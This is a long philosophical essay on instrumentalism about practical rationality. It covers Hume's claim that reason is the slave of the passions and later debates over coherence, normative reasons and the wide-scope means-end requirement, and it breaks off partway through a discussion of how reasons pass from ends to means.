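# Instrumentalism about practical rationality and the authority of means-end reasoning

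## What instrumentalism says and what it denies

Practical rationality is rationality in what people do and decide, rather than in what they believe. Instrumentalism is the view that practical rationality requires only that agents take effective means to their ends, and includes no standard for assessing final ends, the things people want for their own sake. On this view, someone who sets out to climb a mountain but refuses to buy boots may be irrational, while someone who would rather spend the year counting blades of grass is not irrational for wanting that. Philosophers usually trace instrumentalism to David Hume, who wrote in 1739 that reason is the slave of the passions. They usually contrast it with Immanuel Kant's view and with rationalism about ends, the view that reason requires or forbids some final ends whatever the agent wants.

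In *Instrumentalism*, Christoph Fehige (2001) states the view that our choice of means can be more or less rational, "but our ends themselves can't." He allows one exception. It can be rational for people to take up or drop an end when doing so affects how well they attain their ends overall, so a smoker who also wants a long life has a reason to try to lose the taste for cigarettes. Otherwise, Fehige thinks it would be presumptuous for a theory of rationality to favour collecting stamps over collecting coins, and he is equally tolerant of someone who wants nothing more than a saucer of mud.

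### Ends, means and intentions

Suppose Ruth intends to be in York by noon, and she knows that only the nine o'clock train will get her there in time. Being in York by noon is her end, meaning something she aims at, and catching the train is her means. If she wants to be in York in order to attend her sister's wedding, being there is an instrumental end, one she has for the sake of another. If she wants to attend the wedding for its own sake, attending it is a final end. Instrumentalists can criticise instrumental ends, since these are also means and can be poor ones, but they decline to judge final ends.

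Philosophers use "means" broadly. A means may cause the end, as flicking a switch lights a room, but it may also be a part of the end or a precondition of it. Playing one bar is a means to playing the sonata, and registering for a conference is a means to attending it (both examples are from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality*, 2013). Ruth's train is a necessary means, because without it she will not be in York by noon. If a coach would also get her there, the train would be merely sufficient, and she could skip it without being irrational. A rational agent need not always choose the most efficient means, because a means to one end may serve or damage her other ends. Jonathan Way, in *Instrumental Rationality*, an entry for the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, points out that a roundabout route from London to Paris may be the sensible one if it passes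 the homes of friends.

Whether an end is desired or intended also matters. Way describes someone who wants to finish a paper tonight and also wants to see a film on its last showing. One of these desires will go unsatisfied, but that isn't irrational. But a person who *intends* to work on the paper and takes no steps towards doing so has gone wrong, as has a person who intends to do both. An intention is a commitment to act, and it has to fit with a person's other intentions in a way that desires need not. If Ruth would merely like to be in York, she can stay in bed without being irrational. The older tradition identified ends with the objects of desire, while much recent work starts from intentions.

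### Coherence, reasons and motives

Now suppose that at a quarter to nine Ruth still intends to be in York by noon and still believes that only the nine o'clock train will get her there in time, yet does not intend to catch it. Her attitudes are incoherent, meaning that they do not fit together. Philosophers call this kind of failure means-end incoherence. Benjamin Kiesewetter and Worsnip, in *Structural Rationality*, stress that one needs to know very little to detect it. An observer can see that Ruth is incoherent without knowing why she is going to York or whether the trip is a good idea. Two observers who disagree about whether she should go can still agree that she is incoherent.

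A normative reason, by contrast, is a consideration that counts in favour of an action. "Normative" here means bearing on what someone ought to do or has reason to do. To find out whether Ruth has a normative reason to catch the train, we have to look at her situation and check, for example, whether the wedding really is today.

A person with a false belief can coherently intend to do something she has no reason to do. In a well-known case, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a woman wants a gin and tonic and believes that a bottle of petrol contains gin. If she intends to mix the liquid with tonic and drink it, her attitudes are fully coherent, but she has no reason to drink petrol, at least if reasons depend on the facts. A person's end may also make an intention coherent without giving him a reason to act on it. Suppose a madman wants above all to start a nuclear war and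 knows that pressing a certain button is the way to do it. He would be coherent in intending to press it, but most people will want to deny that he has any good reason to.

There is also the motive, the reason that explains why someone acted. Derek Parfit (2001), in *Rationality and Reasons*, imagines himself jumping into a canal because he falsely believes that his hotel is on fire. His belief explains the jump, but he had no normative reason to jump. If the canal was frozen and he had failed to notice, he had a normative reason *not* to jump, but it could not motivate him because he was unaware of it. Parfit adds that the jump may still have been rational, since he thinks rationality depends on what a person believes and reasons depend on the facts. Sometimes one consideration is both motive and normative reason. A finance minister might introduce a sugar tax because it will reduce child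 obesity, which also counts in the tax's favour. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016), a corrupt minister introduces the same tax to help a spouse's low-sugar drinks company, and that motive does not count in the tax's favour.

Instrumentalism is a theory of rationality, not of psychology, so it does not require instrumentalists to think that people pursue their ends efficiently or that everyone is secretly calculating. Fehige stresses that rationality is an ideal, and that people's failure to live up to it is no objection to the ideal.

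### Where reasons come from

Theories of normative reasons differ on what makes something a reason. Desire-based theories explain every normative reason by the agent's desires, either the actual ones or those the agent would have if suitably informed. Value-based theories explain reasons by what is good or worth achieving, whether or not the agent wants it. On hybrid views, which Heathwood places between the two in *Desire-Based Theories of Reasons, Pleasure, and Welfare*, some reasons come from desires and others from values.

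In everyday cases the rival theories tend to give the same answer, so such cases will not settle the dispute. Ronnie loves dancing, and there will be dancing at tonight's party, so he has a reason to go. A desire-based theorist says he has this reason because going would get him something he wants. Parfit, who holds that desires never provide reasons, can agree that Ronnie should go. His explanation is that Ronnie would enjoy the party because he likes dancing, and that this enjoyment counts in favour of going. On this account, desires matter only through other facts that depend on them.

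Desire-based and value-based theories differ over what makes a reason strong. Most desire-based theorists think it depends on how strongly the agent wants the thing, while value-based theorists think it depends on how valuable the thing is. The theories differ most over reasons for having desires. Parfit thinks these are the most important practical reasons, and that desire-based theories cannot account for them. If Ruth asks why she should care about her sister's wedding, a value-based theorist can point to something good about it, but a desire-based theorist can point only to other things she wants, and eventually there are no further desires to cite.

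If the madman most wants to start a nuclear war, all his desires considered, then desire-based theories imply that he ought to press the button, while value-based theories presumably do not. Appealing to informed rather than actual desires may help in many cases, since people often want things only because they misunderstand them. But the madman might still want a nuclear war even if he fully understood what one is like.

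### Four claims under one name

People who call practical rationality "only instrumental" may mean quite different things, and which arguments apply to their view depends on what they mean. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes four readings, two of which look hopeless as stated.

The claim that means-end incoherence is the only practical incoherence omits some obvious failures. If Ruth believes she ought to visit her father and refuses to intend it, she is incoherent, though she has not neglected a means to anything she intends. She is also incoherent if she intends to be in York at noon and to have lunch in London at noon, knowing that she cannot do both. A natural repair is to claim that practical rationality consists in coherence generally, with means-end coherence as one part of it. Way finds that more plausible, and many philosophers have held something like it. But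 the repaired claim is not automatically instrumentalist. Michael Smith accepts that to be rational is to be coherent, and argues that coherence makes it rational to be moral.

According to the transmission thesis, a reason for an end is passed on to the means to that end: if there is reason for Ruth to be in York, there is reason for her to catch the train. This thesis would be self-defeating as the whole truth about reasons, because there would then be no reason for any end, and so nobody would have a reason to do anything. The philosopher Donald Hubin, as Sobel explains in a review of his work, calls the transmission thesis "pure instrumentalism" and observes that it does not explain where reasons come from. Followers of Hume add a separate thesis, that reasons rest on desires, but a value-based theorist can accept transmission just as easily and add a different one.

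A desire-based theorist has to accept that every reason is a reason to bring about something the agent desires. Value-based theorists deny that the agent must desire it, and some of them also deny that every reason is a reason to bring something about. For example, a person can have a reason to keep silent at a funeral because silence honours the dead, even if it produces nothing further.

Instrumentalists hold that all deliberation is about means. Desire-based theorists have to accept this too, at least up to a point, because on their theory reflecting on one's final ends can only mean finding out what one in fact wants. Millgram notes that in discussions of practical reasoning, "Humean" now just means a view of this kind.

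This last claim is less crude than it sounds, because finding out what one wants can be hard work. Fehige discusses Henry Richardson's story about a politician who plans to use the homeless to impress voters. While thinking the plan through, the politician comes to find their condition appalling and ends up wanting to help them whether or not it wins votes. Richardson takes this to be deliberation producing a new final end. Fehige replies that the politician has discovered what he already cared about, because on Fehige's account a desire is, roughly, a disposition to be pleased by the thought of something when one pictures it fully. A theorist who builds more into the notion of desire can redescribe more of what looks like reasoning about ends as self-discovery. Fehige accepts the name "moderate instrumentalism" for the resulting view.

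A desire-based theory also allows that people can go wrong in what they aim at. If a man wants health more than anything but out of habit intends to smoke, we can criticize that intention by appealing to his own stronger desire.

Kiesewetter and Worsnip argue that facts about coherence do not establish that there are desire-based reasons. The argument they reject is that it is irrational not to take the means to one's ends, and to be irrational is to ignore one's reasons, so having an end must give one reasons. They adapt a counterexample from Stephen Darwall, in which Jo intends to kill Jay in the most violent way possible and believes that this means using a cleaver, but does not intend to use one. Jo is certainly incoherent, but if the argument were sound, Jo would also have a strong reason to use the cleaver, merely from having formed a murderous intention.

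Darwall denies that someone who is irrational must be ignoring a reason. Jo's attitudes conflict, and that conflict can be a fault in itself, even if nothing counts in favour of using the cleaver. On one popular formulation, the means-end requirement has wide scope, so Jo could satisfy it by giving up the plan to kill. Darwall's view seems right, and it removes an easy argument for the desire-based theory. Ruth's muddle over the train is plainly irrational, but that alone doesn't show that reasons come from desires.

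### Why the view attracts people, and what is at stake

Instrumentalism is appealing partly because it seems to need no special defence. Robert Nozick called instrumental rationality the default theory, and almost everyone agrees that taking means to one's ends is at least part of being rational. Fehige illustrates the appeal with two cases. In the first, a man wants to be rid of a toothache. He knows that only aspirin would help and that taking it conflicts with none of his other projects, yet he does not think it advisable to take one. Something is badly wrong with his thinking. In the second, a man rightly believes that taking an aspirin would fulfil none of his desires, past, present or future. If he asks why he should take one, we seem to have no answer.

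The toothache case supports only the modest claim that means-end reasoning is part of rationality. To show that it is all of rationality, Fehige needs the case of the other man, who has no pain to relieve. That case is weaker evidence than it looks. An aspirin would do the man no good, so a value-based theorist can also say that he has no reason to take it.

Instrumentalism's other attraction is that it appears to fit a scientific picture of the mind. Criticising people's final ends seems to require objective values, standards that hold independently of what anyone is motivated to pursue, and many philosophers doubt that the world described by the sciences contains any. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason* sets out the argument that, without such values, practical reason can only work out the means to ends that human psychology supplies, which the sociologist Max Weber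 called *Zweckrationalität*. But the demand to take the means to one's ends itself looks like an objective norm, binding on people whether or not they care about it. Parfit, an opponent of instrumentalism, concedes that desire-based theories are nonetheless the most widely accepted, and that economists and other social scientists often build them into their definition of rationality.

The debate over instrumentalism matters most for the authority of morality. As Way points out, if practical rationality is wholly instrumental, it is rational to be moral only when being moral is a good means to one's ends, and it is easy to imagine people for whom it is not. Mark Schroeder thinks the Humean theory of reasons is philosophically interesting mainly because it is supposed to support scepticism about whether morality is universal or objective. In Kant's terms, instrumentalists recognise hypothetical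 imperatives, which bind an agent only if they have a particular end ("catch the nine o'clock train, if you mean to be in York by noon"), but no categorical ones, which would bind an agent whatever their ends.

Self-destruction raises the same question. A habitual smoker who wants health above all is acting against his own strongest desire, so an instrumentalist can fault his reasoning. But if a smoker understands the risks completely and does not care about living past fifty, the instrumentalist cannot accuse him of a mistake of reason without finding some other desire that the smoking frustrates. The instrumentalist can still pity him, or call the madman with the button wicked and do everything possible to stop him. But if the madman most wants to start the war, all his desires considered, the instrumentalist has to admit that the madman need not be reasoning badly when he presses the button.

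## Hume on reason and the passions

Hume's reputation as the founder of instrumentalism rests mostly on a few pages of his *Treatise of Human Nature*, in the section *Of the influencing motives of the will*. He attacks the old idea that people are virtuous to the extent that their reason masters their passions. By "passion" he means desires and aversions as well as emotions such as anger and grief. He argues that reason alone can never move anyone to act, and that it can never oppose a passion in directing the will.

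In *Hume and Humeans on Practical Reason*, Mason (2005) reads these pages as a reply to two British rationalists, Samuel Clarke and William Wollaston. Clarke held that we use reason to grasp unchanging facts about right conduct, which bind us directly. Wollaston held that actions assert things, and that an immoral action asserts a falsehood. Against these opponents, it mattered to Hume whether a passion or an action could be true or false, though the question now looks rather odd.

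### What reason does

Hume thinks people reason in two ways. They work out relations between ideas, as in mathematics, or they work out from experience what causes what. Mathematics on its own never moves anyone to act. A merchant adds up an account only because he wants to know what sum will pay his debt. Reasoning about causes can guide action, but only if the person already cares about something. The prospect of pleasure or pain makes us want a thing or want to avoid it, and this feeling spreads to whatever we believe would bring the thing about. The impulse, Hume writes, "arises not from reason, but is only directed by it." If Ruth wants to be in York by noon and works out that only the nine o'clock train will get her there, she will come to want to catch it. Learning the timetable wouldn't move her if she didn't care about getting to York.

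Hume infers that reason cannot hold a passion back either, because only an opposing impulse could do that, and he has just argued that reason supplies no impulses. Here he writes that reason is the slave of the passions. The argument so far is psychological, and Hume has a separate argument about whether reason can find fault with a passion.

### Why a passion cannot be false

Hume calls a passion an "original existence", meaning that it is not a copy of anything else. If Ruth believes that the train leaves at nine, her belief represents the train as leaving at nine, and it is false if the train leaves at ten. Anger, according to Hume, represents nothing. When he is angry, he no more refers to some other object than when he is thirsty, or sick, or over five feet tall. He concludes that a passion can't be contrary to reason, because only something that misrepresents its object can be.

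In *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason*, a section of Book 3 of the *Treatise*, Hume explains the conception of reason behind this argument. He defines reason as "the discovery of truth or falshood", and truth as agreement with either the relations between ideas or the facts. He extends the conclusion from passions to volitions and actions, since they cannot agree or disagree with these relations or facts either.

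Hume's comparison of anger with height looks wrong, because people are usually angry at someone about something. Millgram (1995), in *Was Hume a Humean?*, explains the comparison by Hume's theory of how thoughts get their content. For Hume, an idea is something like a mental picture, and it is a picture of whatever it resembles. Every visible feature of the picture therefore helps determine what it is about. Writing "belief" across the top of a mental landscape would only make it a picture of a different landscape, one with writing in the sky. So the difference between believing something and imagining it has to lie in the picture's brightness, which Hume calls vivacity. Desire cannot be a degree of vivacity, because more evidence makes a belief more vivid but never turns it into a desire. Millgram concludes that Hume had to treat desires as states without content, and that modern instrumentalists,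 who reject this theory of content, cannot use the arguments that depend on it.

That may be too hasty, because Hume can make his argument without a theory of mental pictures. Ruth's desire to be in York is about York, but if she never gets there, her desire is unsatisfied rather than false, because desires are not meant to describe the world correctly.

The bigger problem is Hume's definition of reason, which is where John Broome, one of the philosophers Mason surveys, thinks the argument goes wrong. If Ruth knowingly plans to be in both York and London at noon, she seems irrational, even though neither of her intentions is false. Anyone who already thinks people can reason badly about what to do will not accept that reason only discovers truths.

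### Two faults and three examples

Hume admits that we may call a passion unreasonable in two kinds of case. The passion may rest on a false supposition, as when someone fears a thing that does not exist, or the person may choose means that are insufficient for the end because they have misjudged what causes what. In the third book, Hume illustrates both mistakes with one example. A man mistakes a disagreeable fruit in the distance for a delicious one, and then goes the wrong way about reaching it. Hume says no third error can enter into our reasoning about what to do. He regards both errors as mistakes of fact, for which the man deserves pity more than blame.

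Three examples then show how much this leaves out. In the best known, a man would rather see the whole world destroyed than have his finger scratched, and Hume says that this preference is not contrary to reason. Hume is denying that a preference can be unreasonable merely because so much is at stake. Broome, in *Reason*, warns against confusing two senses of "reason". "Contrary to reason" here means irrational, and the man may have a reason not to have the preference even if it is not irrational. Hume's view does not excuse the man either, because he says in the third book that actions can be laudable or blameable even though they cannot be reasonable or unreasonable.

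In another example, Hume imagines choosing his own total ruin to spare a complete stranger the slightest uneasiness. He is denying that reason requires self-interest. He finds no error of reason in disregarding his own interests this way, just as he finds none in disregarding everyone else's by preferring the destruction of the world to the scratching of his finger.

The last example is a preference for one's own "acknowledg'd lesser good" over one's greater good. The word "acknowledg'd" rules out a mistake, since the person knows which good is greater and still wants the other more. Hume holds that a trivial good can, in the right circumstances, produce a stronger desire than a great one, and he finds this no stranger than a well-placed one-pound weight lifting a hundred pounds. He is denying that reason requires us to want most what we judge best for ourselves, which conflicts with the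 view that prudence is a requirement of reason.

Hume then adds that even when a passion rests on a false judgment, strictly speaking the judgment is unreasonable, not the passion. Commentators have argued about this qualification ever since.

### Was Hume an instrumentalist?

Many philosophers have assumed that Hume was an instrumentalist. In *Hume's (Ad Hoc?) Appeal to the Calm Passions*, Qu summarizes the familiar picture, in which the passions set our goals and reason only reveals how to achieve them. Hume's remark about insufficient means seems to fit this picture, since the view that a choice of means can be unreasonable but an end never can is close to the definition of instrumentalism.

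The fault Hume describes is a misjudgment about causes. He never says that a person who knows the means to his end and ignores them is unreasonable, and this is the person instrumentalists want to criticise. Hume does say that once he learns that certain actions will not get him what he wants, they "must become indifferent" to him. In context this looks like a prediction, though on its own it could be read as a requirement. He has just said that our passions yield without any opposition the moment we see our mistake. Millgram notes that elsewhere in the *Treatise* Hume thinks a person who has already started may well want to carry on regardless.

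The examples don't fit a desire-based theory either. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a desire-based theorist can criticize choosing total ruin, just as they can criticize a habitual smoker's choice to have a cigarette, for going against the person's own strongest desires. Hume's principle allows that criticism only if a false belief is involved. Bernard Williams later called the simplest desire-based account of reasons the "sub-Humean model" because he thought Hume's own views were more complex.

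Millgram therefore reads Hume as a sceptic who denies that there is any practical reasoning, even from ends to means. He argues partly that Hume's arguments are valid only if they have this conclusion. If all reasoning is either mathematical or about matters of fact, and neither kind ends in a decision, then no reasoning ends in a decision. In Millgram's example, most people who want a persimmon stop wanting it when they realise that it is unripe and will taste of chalk. On the sceptical reading, this is just a lucky fact about how people work. Someone who still wants the chalky fruit has made no mistake. Neither has someone who wants a ripe persimmon, knows there is one on top of the refrigerator, has no competing desires, and doesn't come to want to fetch it.

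Defenders of the instrumentalist reading often point out that Hume only says reason *alone* cannot produce action, which leaves room for reasoning that starts from desires. Millgram replies that on the instrumentalist model desires are among the premises of practical reasoning. Nearly all reasoning needs premises, so if reason did not work "alone" whenever it needed them, Hume would have said nothing special about action. Hume must mean that reasoning stops once it has produced a belief. If a passion then combines with the belief and the person acts, this happens after the reasoning is over.

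Jean Hampton also reads Hume this way in *Does Hume Have an Instrumental Conception of Practical Reason?* (1995). So does Christine Korsgaard, who uses Hume's texts to argue that there cannot be a requirement to take means without requirements on ends. Some of Hume's admirers support this reading too. In *What's Special About Humeanism* (1999), Hubin defends a theory he calls Humean but says that Hume himself seems to have had no theory of practical rationality.

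Hume seems to have meant this sceptical view, though some readers find it too extreme to attribute to a great philosopher. Nicholas Sturgeon, whom Millgram quotes, finds it in the *Treatise* along with two other models of practical reasoning, but doubts that Hume took it seriously. In the third book, however, Hume repeats that people call actions and passions unreasonable only in "a figurative and improper way of speaking". He argues that actions cannot be reasonable or unreasonable, so their being right or wrong cannot consist in their being reasonable or unreasonable. If he did not mean this strictly, he lost one of his main arguments against Clarke and Wollaston.

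Hume may have softened his position later. Millgram points to the Appendix to the *Treatise*, where Hume withdraws the claim that ideas of the same object can differ only in vivacity. Hume does not repeat the arguments about original existences in his second *Enquiry*, and one passage in an appendix to that book sounds like instrumentalism.

Hume can also be read more moderately, as giving practical reason a role. Kieran Setiya's *Hume on Practical Reason* (2004) objects to the sceptical interpretation, and Persu's *Instrumentelle Rationalität und Skeptizismus* pairs it with Hampton's paper as a classic text on the problem. Much depends on what Hume means by "reason". If he uses the word only for the faculty that discovers truths, he can deny that reason governs action without denying that people can direct their lives well or badly. Mason observes that a sceptic about practical reason in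 this broader sense would have to hold the very radical view that human beings are incapable of directing their plans and actions in better or worse ways.

Mason discusses a version of this idea from Elizabeth Radcliffe. A woman has had a success that her friend would envy. When she sets aside her own position and considers cruelty from a general point of view, she feels displeasure at it, so she believes she ought to avoid being cruel. She works out from experience that she can avoid it here only by not talking about her success, and concludes that she ought to keep quiet. Radcliffe is happy to call Hume an instrumentalist because this reasoning about means bears on what the woman does. But if she boasts anyway, Hume, on Radcliffe's reading, would call her less virtuous than she might be, rather than irrational.

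The sceptics seem to be right about the strict claim, and the moderates are right that Hume still has standards for conduct. Those standards come from our approval and disapproval of people's characters, not from rules of reason. On either reading, modern instrumentalists can cite Hume for the claim that final ends are beyond rational criticism, but they will have to look elsewhere for the authority of means-end reasoning.

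### Calm passions

Hume holds that reason never opposes passion, so he must explain what happens when someone resists temptation. Suppose a man at a party wants a fourth glass of wine, thinks about tomorrow morning, and goes home. It feels as if his reason has overruled a desire. Hume answers that some passions are so calm that we hardly feel them and know them mainly by their effects. His examples include benevolence, love of life, kindness to children, and a general appetite for good and aversion to evil. Reasoning is calm too, so we easily mistake these passions for reason. On Hume's account, the man goes home because a calm passion was stronger than his desire for wine.

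A calm passion need not be weak. Resentment can be a settled disposition that causes no disorder in the mind, or a violent reaction to an injury that makes the victim want the other person to suffer, whatever the consequences. Hume observes that people often knowingly act against their interests, but also often resist a violent passion for the sake of those interests. Whether the calm or the violent passion prevails depends on a person's general character or present mood. Hume calls the prevalence of calm passions over violent ones "strength of mind", and adds that nobody has it all the time.

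The calm passions let Hume explain prudent behaviour without a rule of prudence. He can explain why the man went home and praise him for it, since strength of mind is a virtue, but he cannot say that staying would have been contrary to reason. Hume introduces the calm passions in these pages to explain why people wrongly believe that reason governs their actions. This counts against the commentators who have hoped to find an account of rational final ends in the calm passions.

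### The burning hotel and the road to Memphis

Suppose we nevertheless take Hume's two faults as a theory of instrumental rationality, on which people are irrational about means if and only if they act on false beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises two objections to this theory.

Broome describes a man who intends to live and knows that his hotel is on fire and that he can escape only if he intends to go through the open window. He sits on the windowsill singing happily until the flames reach him. He has no false belief, so he commits neither of the faults Hume recognises, but he is clearly instrumentally irrational. Less dramatic cases are common. Korsgaard points out that rage, depression or grief can keep people from taking means that they know they need.

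Hume might reply that the case is impossible. On his account a desire spreads to its known means, so if the man feels no pull towards the window, perhaps he doesn't really want to live, or wants something else more. Stephen Finlay has defended the general claim that nobody can intend an end without intending the means. But Hume cannot easily say this, because he holds that we learn what causes what only from experience, never by reasoning alone. If so, a desire to live that fails to spread to the window is at least conceivable. Moreover, if people always take the means they know to be necessary to their ends, nobody can violate the means-end requirement, and it is hard to see what it requires of anyone.

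Hume does better to admit that the case is possible and deny that the man is acting contrary to reason. He can still say that something is badly wrong with the man, since he lacks a trait that is useful to its owner, and people of ordinary sympathy would be appalled. Mason suggests on Hume's behalf that if we insist the failing must be one of *reason*, we assume what the rationalist was supposed to prove. This reply is consistent and fits what Hume wrote, but it is less convincing when the end is wicked. Jo, who intends a murder and ignores the cleaver she believes she needs, is muddled in much the same way as the man on the windowsill, and we can see this without deciding whether her muddle is useful or regrettable. The fault seems to lie in how her attitudes fit together, and Hume has no name for that kind of fault.

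The other objection concerns a traveller who intends to get to Memphis, believes that he must stay on highway 95 north to get there, and intends to stay on it. The road does not go to Memphis, so his means are insufficient for his end, and by Hume's list he is unreasonable. Yet his attitudes are coherent, and even his belief may be rational if he has good evidence that the road goes to Memphis. He is in the same position as Parfit jumping into the canal.

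Hume can accept most of this. He doesn't blame people for such mistakes, and he says that only the traveller's judgment is contrary to reason, not his intention. By "contrary to reason" he means little more than "false", which the judgment about the road is. But then he isn't talking about rationality in the modern sense, even when he discusses beliefs. A traveller who trusted a good map with a misprint and one who guessed wrong would both have beliefs contrary to reason, but we would normally call only the second irrational.

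## What the means-end requirement requires

Jo, who intends to kill with a cleaver but does not intend to use one, seems to break the same rule as the man who sits singing on the windowsill of a burning hotel. A first version of the rule might be that if you intend an end and something is a means to it, you must intend the means. This demands too much in several ways, and philosophers have gradually revised it.

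### Repairing the simple rule

The means-end requirement has to concern what people believe. If the railway has moved Ruth's train to half past eight and she doesn't know, she isn't incoherent for failing to intend to catch the half past eight train. The requirement also applies only if she believes the means is necessary, since she could coherently skip the train if she thought a coach would do.

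People need not always intend the means they believe necessary to their ends. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a dentist who intends to remove a tooth and believes that she can't do it without causing pain. She need not intend to cause the pain, because she expects to cause it whether or not she intends to. But she must intend to use her instruments, since she won't remove the tooth otherwise. The means-end requirement therefore applies only when a person believes that *intending* the means is necessary, not just that the means is necessary.

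Timing also matters, because someone who intends an end but not the means is incoherent only if she believes she must intend the means now. A new doctoral student, for example, intends to earn her degree and knows that she will have to intend to submit the final paperwork once her dissertation is finished. She can coherently leave that intention for later, trusting herself to form it when the time comes.

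With these repairs, a person violates the requirement if she intends an end, believes that she will achieve it only if she now intends a certain means, and does not now intend that means. Some philosophers say instead that she *refuses* to intend it, which would excuse someone who hasn't thought about it yet. The philosopher Joseph Raz observes that opportunities for this kind of incoherence may be very rare. At a quarter to nine, Ruth violates the requirement only if she thinks she will miss the train unless she makes up her mind now.

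Uncertain beliefs cause a further difficulty. Suppose a man believes that he will arrive on time only if he steals his neighbour's car, which he is unwilling to do, but thinks there is a very small chance that he could make it by bicycle. It may seem rational for him to keep intending to arrive on time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that he can rationally keep arriving on time as a goal without intending it. That seems right, since he can hardly plan the rest of his morning around arriving on time.

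Some philosophers reject this focus on intentions and necessary means. Sergio Tenenbaum's theory, which Brunero discusses, starts from intentional actions and also covers means that are merely sufficient. *The Instrumental Rule* (Fix 2020) departs further from the usual view, holding that the rule is to take means that actually suffice for one's end, rather than to intend means that one believes necessary. The traveller who stays on highway 95 because he mistakenly thinks it goes to Memphis satisfies the standard requirement but breaks Fix's rule. Fix argues that this rule explains everything the standard one does, and also why some exercises of the will are correct and others are not.

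The traveller's plan has gone wrong, but it is less clear that Fix's rule captures incoherence. Suppose Ruth still intends to be in York and is convinced that only the train will do, but ignores the train and wanders onto a coach that happens to be going there. What she does suffices for her end, but her attitudes are as incoherent as before. Fix could reply that she didn't take the coach *as a means* to anything, but that reply makes her beliefs relevant after all.

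### Narrow scope and wide scope

Philosophers who agree about when someone is incoherent still disagree about what the requirement demands of her. Let I(E) stand for "you intend to do E" and I(M) for "you intend to do M". Let B stand for "you believe that you will do E only if you now intend to do M", and O(...) for "you ought to make it the case that ...". The arrow means "if ... then". There are two main readings:

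Narrow scope: (I(E) & B) → O(I(M))

Wide scope: O((I(E) & B) → I(M))

On the narrow-scope reading, if you intend the end and have the belief, you ought to intend the means. On the wide-scope reading, you ought to make it the case that *if* you intend the end and have the belief, you intend the means. The wide-scope version forbids intending the end and having the belief without intending the means, but it does not single out any one of these attitudes.

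The narrow-scope version gives the wrong result in Jo's case. It implies that, given her plan and her belief about the cleaver, she *ought* to intend to use one. But she ought not to intend that, and deciding to commit a murder can't have changed this. Philosophers call this problem bootstrapping, because Jo would create an "ought" just by making a decision. Rippon (2011), in *In Defense of the Wide-Scope Instrumental Principle*, gives another example. On the narrow-scope version, even if there is no reason to drink the petrol in a glass, you could give yourself one by deciding to fill your stomach with any liquid.

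One response is to weaken the narrow-scope version, so that Jo merely has *a reason* to intend to use the cleaver. Some philosophers accept that result, but the weaker principle no longer explains what is wrong with her. In *Defending the Wide-Scope Approach to Instrumental Reason*, Way imagines that you are at a fair, intend to ride the rollercoaster, believe that you must stand in line to do so, and don't intend to stand in line. Perhaps you have some reason to stand in line. But people often fail to do things they have some reason to do, and there is nothing wrong with that when they have better reasons not to. Intending to ride without intending to stand in line, however, is definitely a mistake, even if you ought not to be at the fair.

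Raz responds, roughly, that people have reason to take the means to an end only if they have undefeated reason to pursue that end, meaning reason that nothing outweighs or cancels. This handles the case of Jo, who has no such reason to kill. However, Rippon points out that it can't explain why a "clever" murderer, who takes effective means, seems more rational in one respect than an "obtuse" one, who doesn't. White (2020), in *Intention and Prediction in Means-End Reasoning*, adds that such accounts go wrong when someone has several permissible options. Suppose Ruth could just as well spend her holiday in Norway or Portugal and decides on Norway. If her reasons for taking means depend only on the merits of the two holidays, she seems to have as much reason as before to book a flight to Lisbon.

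The wide-scope version avoids bootstrapping without becoming too weak. Jo can satisfy it by giving up the murder, so it doesn't follow that she ought to intend to use a cleaver. But it does follow that something is wrong with her as she is. Rippon explains why the "ought" doesn't follow by comparing it with necessity. Necessarily, if the cat is on the mat, something is on the mat. But even when the cat is on the mat, it doesn't follow that something is *necessarily* on the mat, since the cat could have been elsewhere. Similarly, the wide-scope requirement and the fact that Jo intends to kill don't together imply that she ought to intend the means.

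In 1973, Thomas Hill proposed a wide-scope reading of Kant: everyone must take the necessary means "or else give up the end". Darwall put it in similar terms in 1983, and Broome has defended versions of it since 1999. Schroeder argues in *The Hypothetical Imperative?* (2005) that Hill and Darwall misread Kant, because a requirement of this form applies to everybody, whatever their ends, and so looks like a categorical imperative.

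Schroeder had already attacked the wide-scope reading itself in *The Scope of Instrumental Reason* (2004). One of his objections, which Rippon reports, is that "ought" relates a person to an action and so cannot apply to a whole conditional. Rippon replies that we can talk about what a person has reason to *make the case*, and a person can make it the case that a conditional is true. This seems a fair answer. Schroeder's more troubling objection concerns the ways someone can stop being incoherent.

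### Three ways out

Suppose a student intends to pass a test, believes that she will pass only if she intends to study, and does not intend to study. Brunero notes that she can escape this incoherence by forming the intention to study, by giving up her intention to pass, or by giving up her belief that she needs to intend to study. Any of these would satisfy the wide-scope requirement, but they do not seem equally rational. Giving up the belief seems worst, because it looks like wishful thinking. Giving up the intention to pass seems better, but not as good as forming the intention to study.

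Brunero argues that these differences do not count against the wide-scope requirement. He compares it, in some respects, to W. D. Ross's prima facie duties, such as the duty to keep promises. Each of these is only one of the things that bear on what a person ought to do. Other requirements can explain why some ways of meeting the wide-scope requirement are worse than others. If the student stops believing that she needs to study merely because studying is dull, she is ignoring her evidence, and we can criticise her for that. But if she learns that the teacher has reused last year's test, which she remembers perfectly, she should give up the belief.

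Way builds part of this into the requirement itself by moving the belief outside the brackets: if you believe that M is necessary for E, then you are rationally required to intend M if you intend E. On this version, the student who gives up her belief doesn't count as complying, because the requirement no longer applies to her. If she keeps the belief, she can still comply by either studying or giving up on the test.

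That choice is harder to defend when someone always makes it the same way. A man who abandons each of his ends as soon as he sees what it would take to achieve it is never incoherent for long, but he is no model of instrumental rationality. Niko Kolodny argues that a requirement meant to guide people must concern how they get out of an incoherent state, and that the wide-scope version is too permissive about this. Rippon replies that a person can have reason to leave a state without having reason to leave it by every available route. For example, someone can have a reason to go to London without having a reason to crawl there.

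Rippon adds that people have reasons to intend some of the ends that this man keeps dropping. In one of his examples, someone with good reason to look after his teeth realises that this means going to the dentist, gets scared, and stops intending to look after them. His attitudes are coherent again, but he still has reason to go to the dentist. Instrumentalists can agree only if they trace that reason to something else he wants, such as avoiding toothache. If he has no such desire, they have to say that he made no mistake in giving up the end.

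### From reasons for ends to reasons for means

Transmission is a separate matter, because it concerns what people have reason to do rather than how their attitudes fit together. Philosophers have found it surprisingly hard to state a principle for when reasons pass from an end to the means. The simplest candidates are:

- Necessary means: if you ought to do E, and M is a necessary means to E, you ought to do M.
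- Sufficient means: if you ought to do E, and M is a sufficient means to E, you ought to do M.

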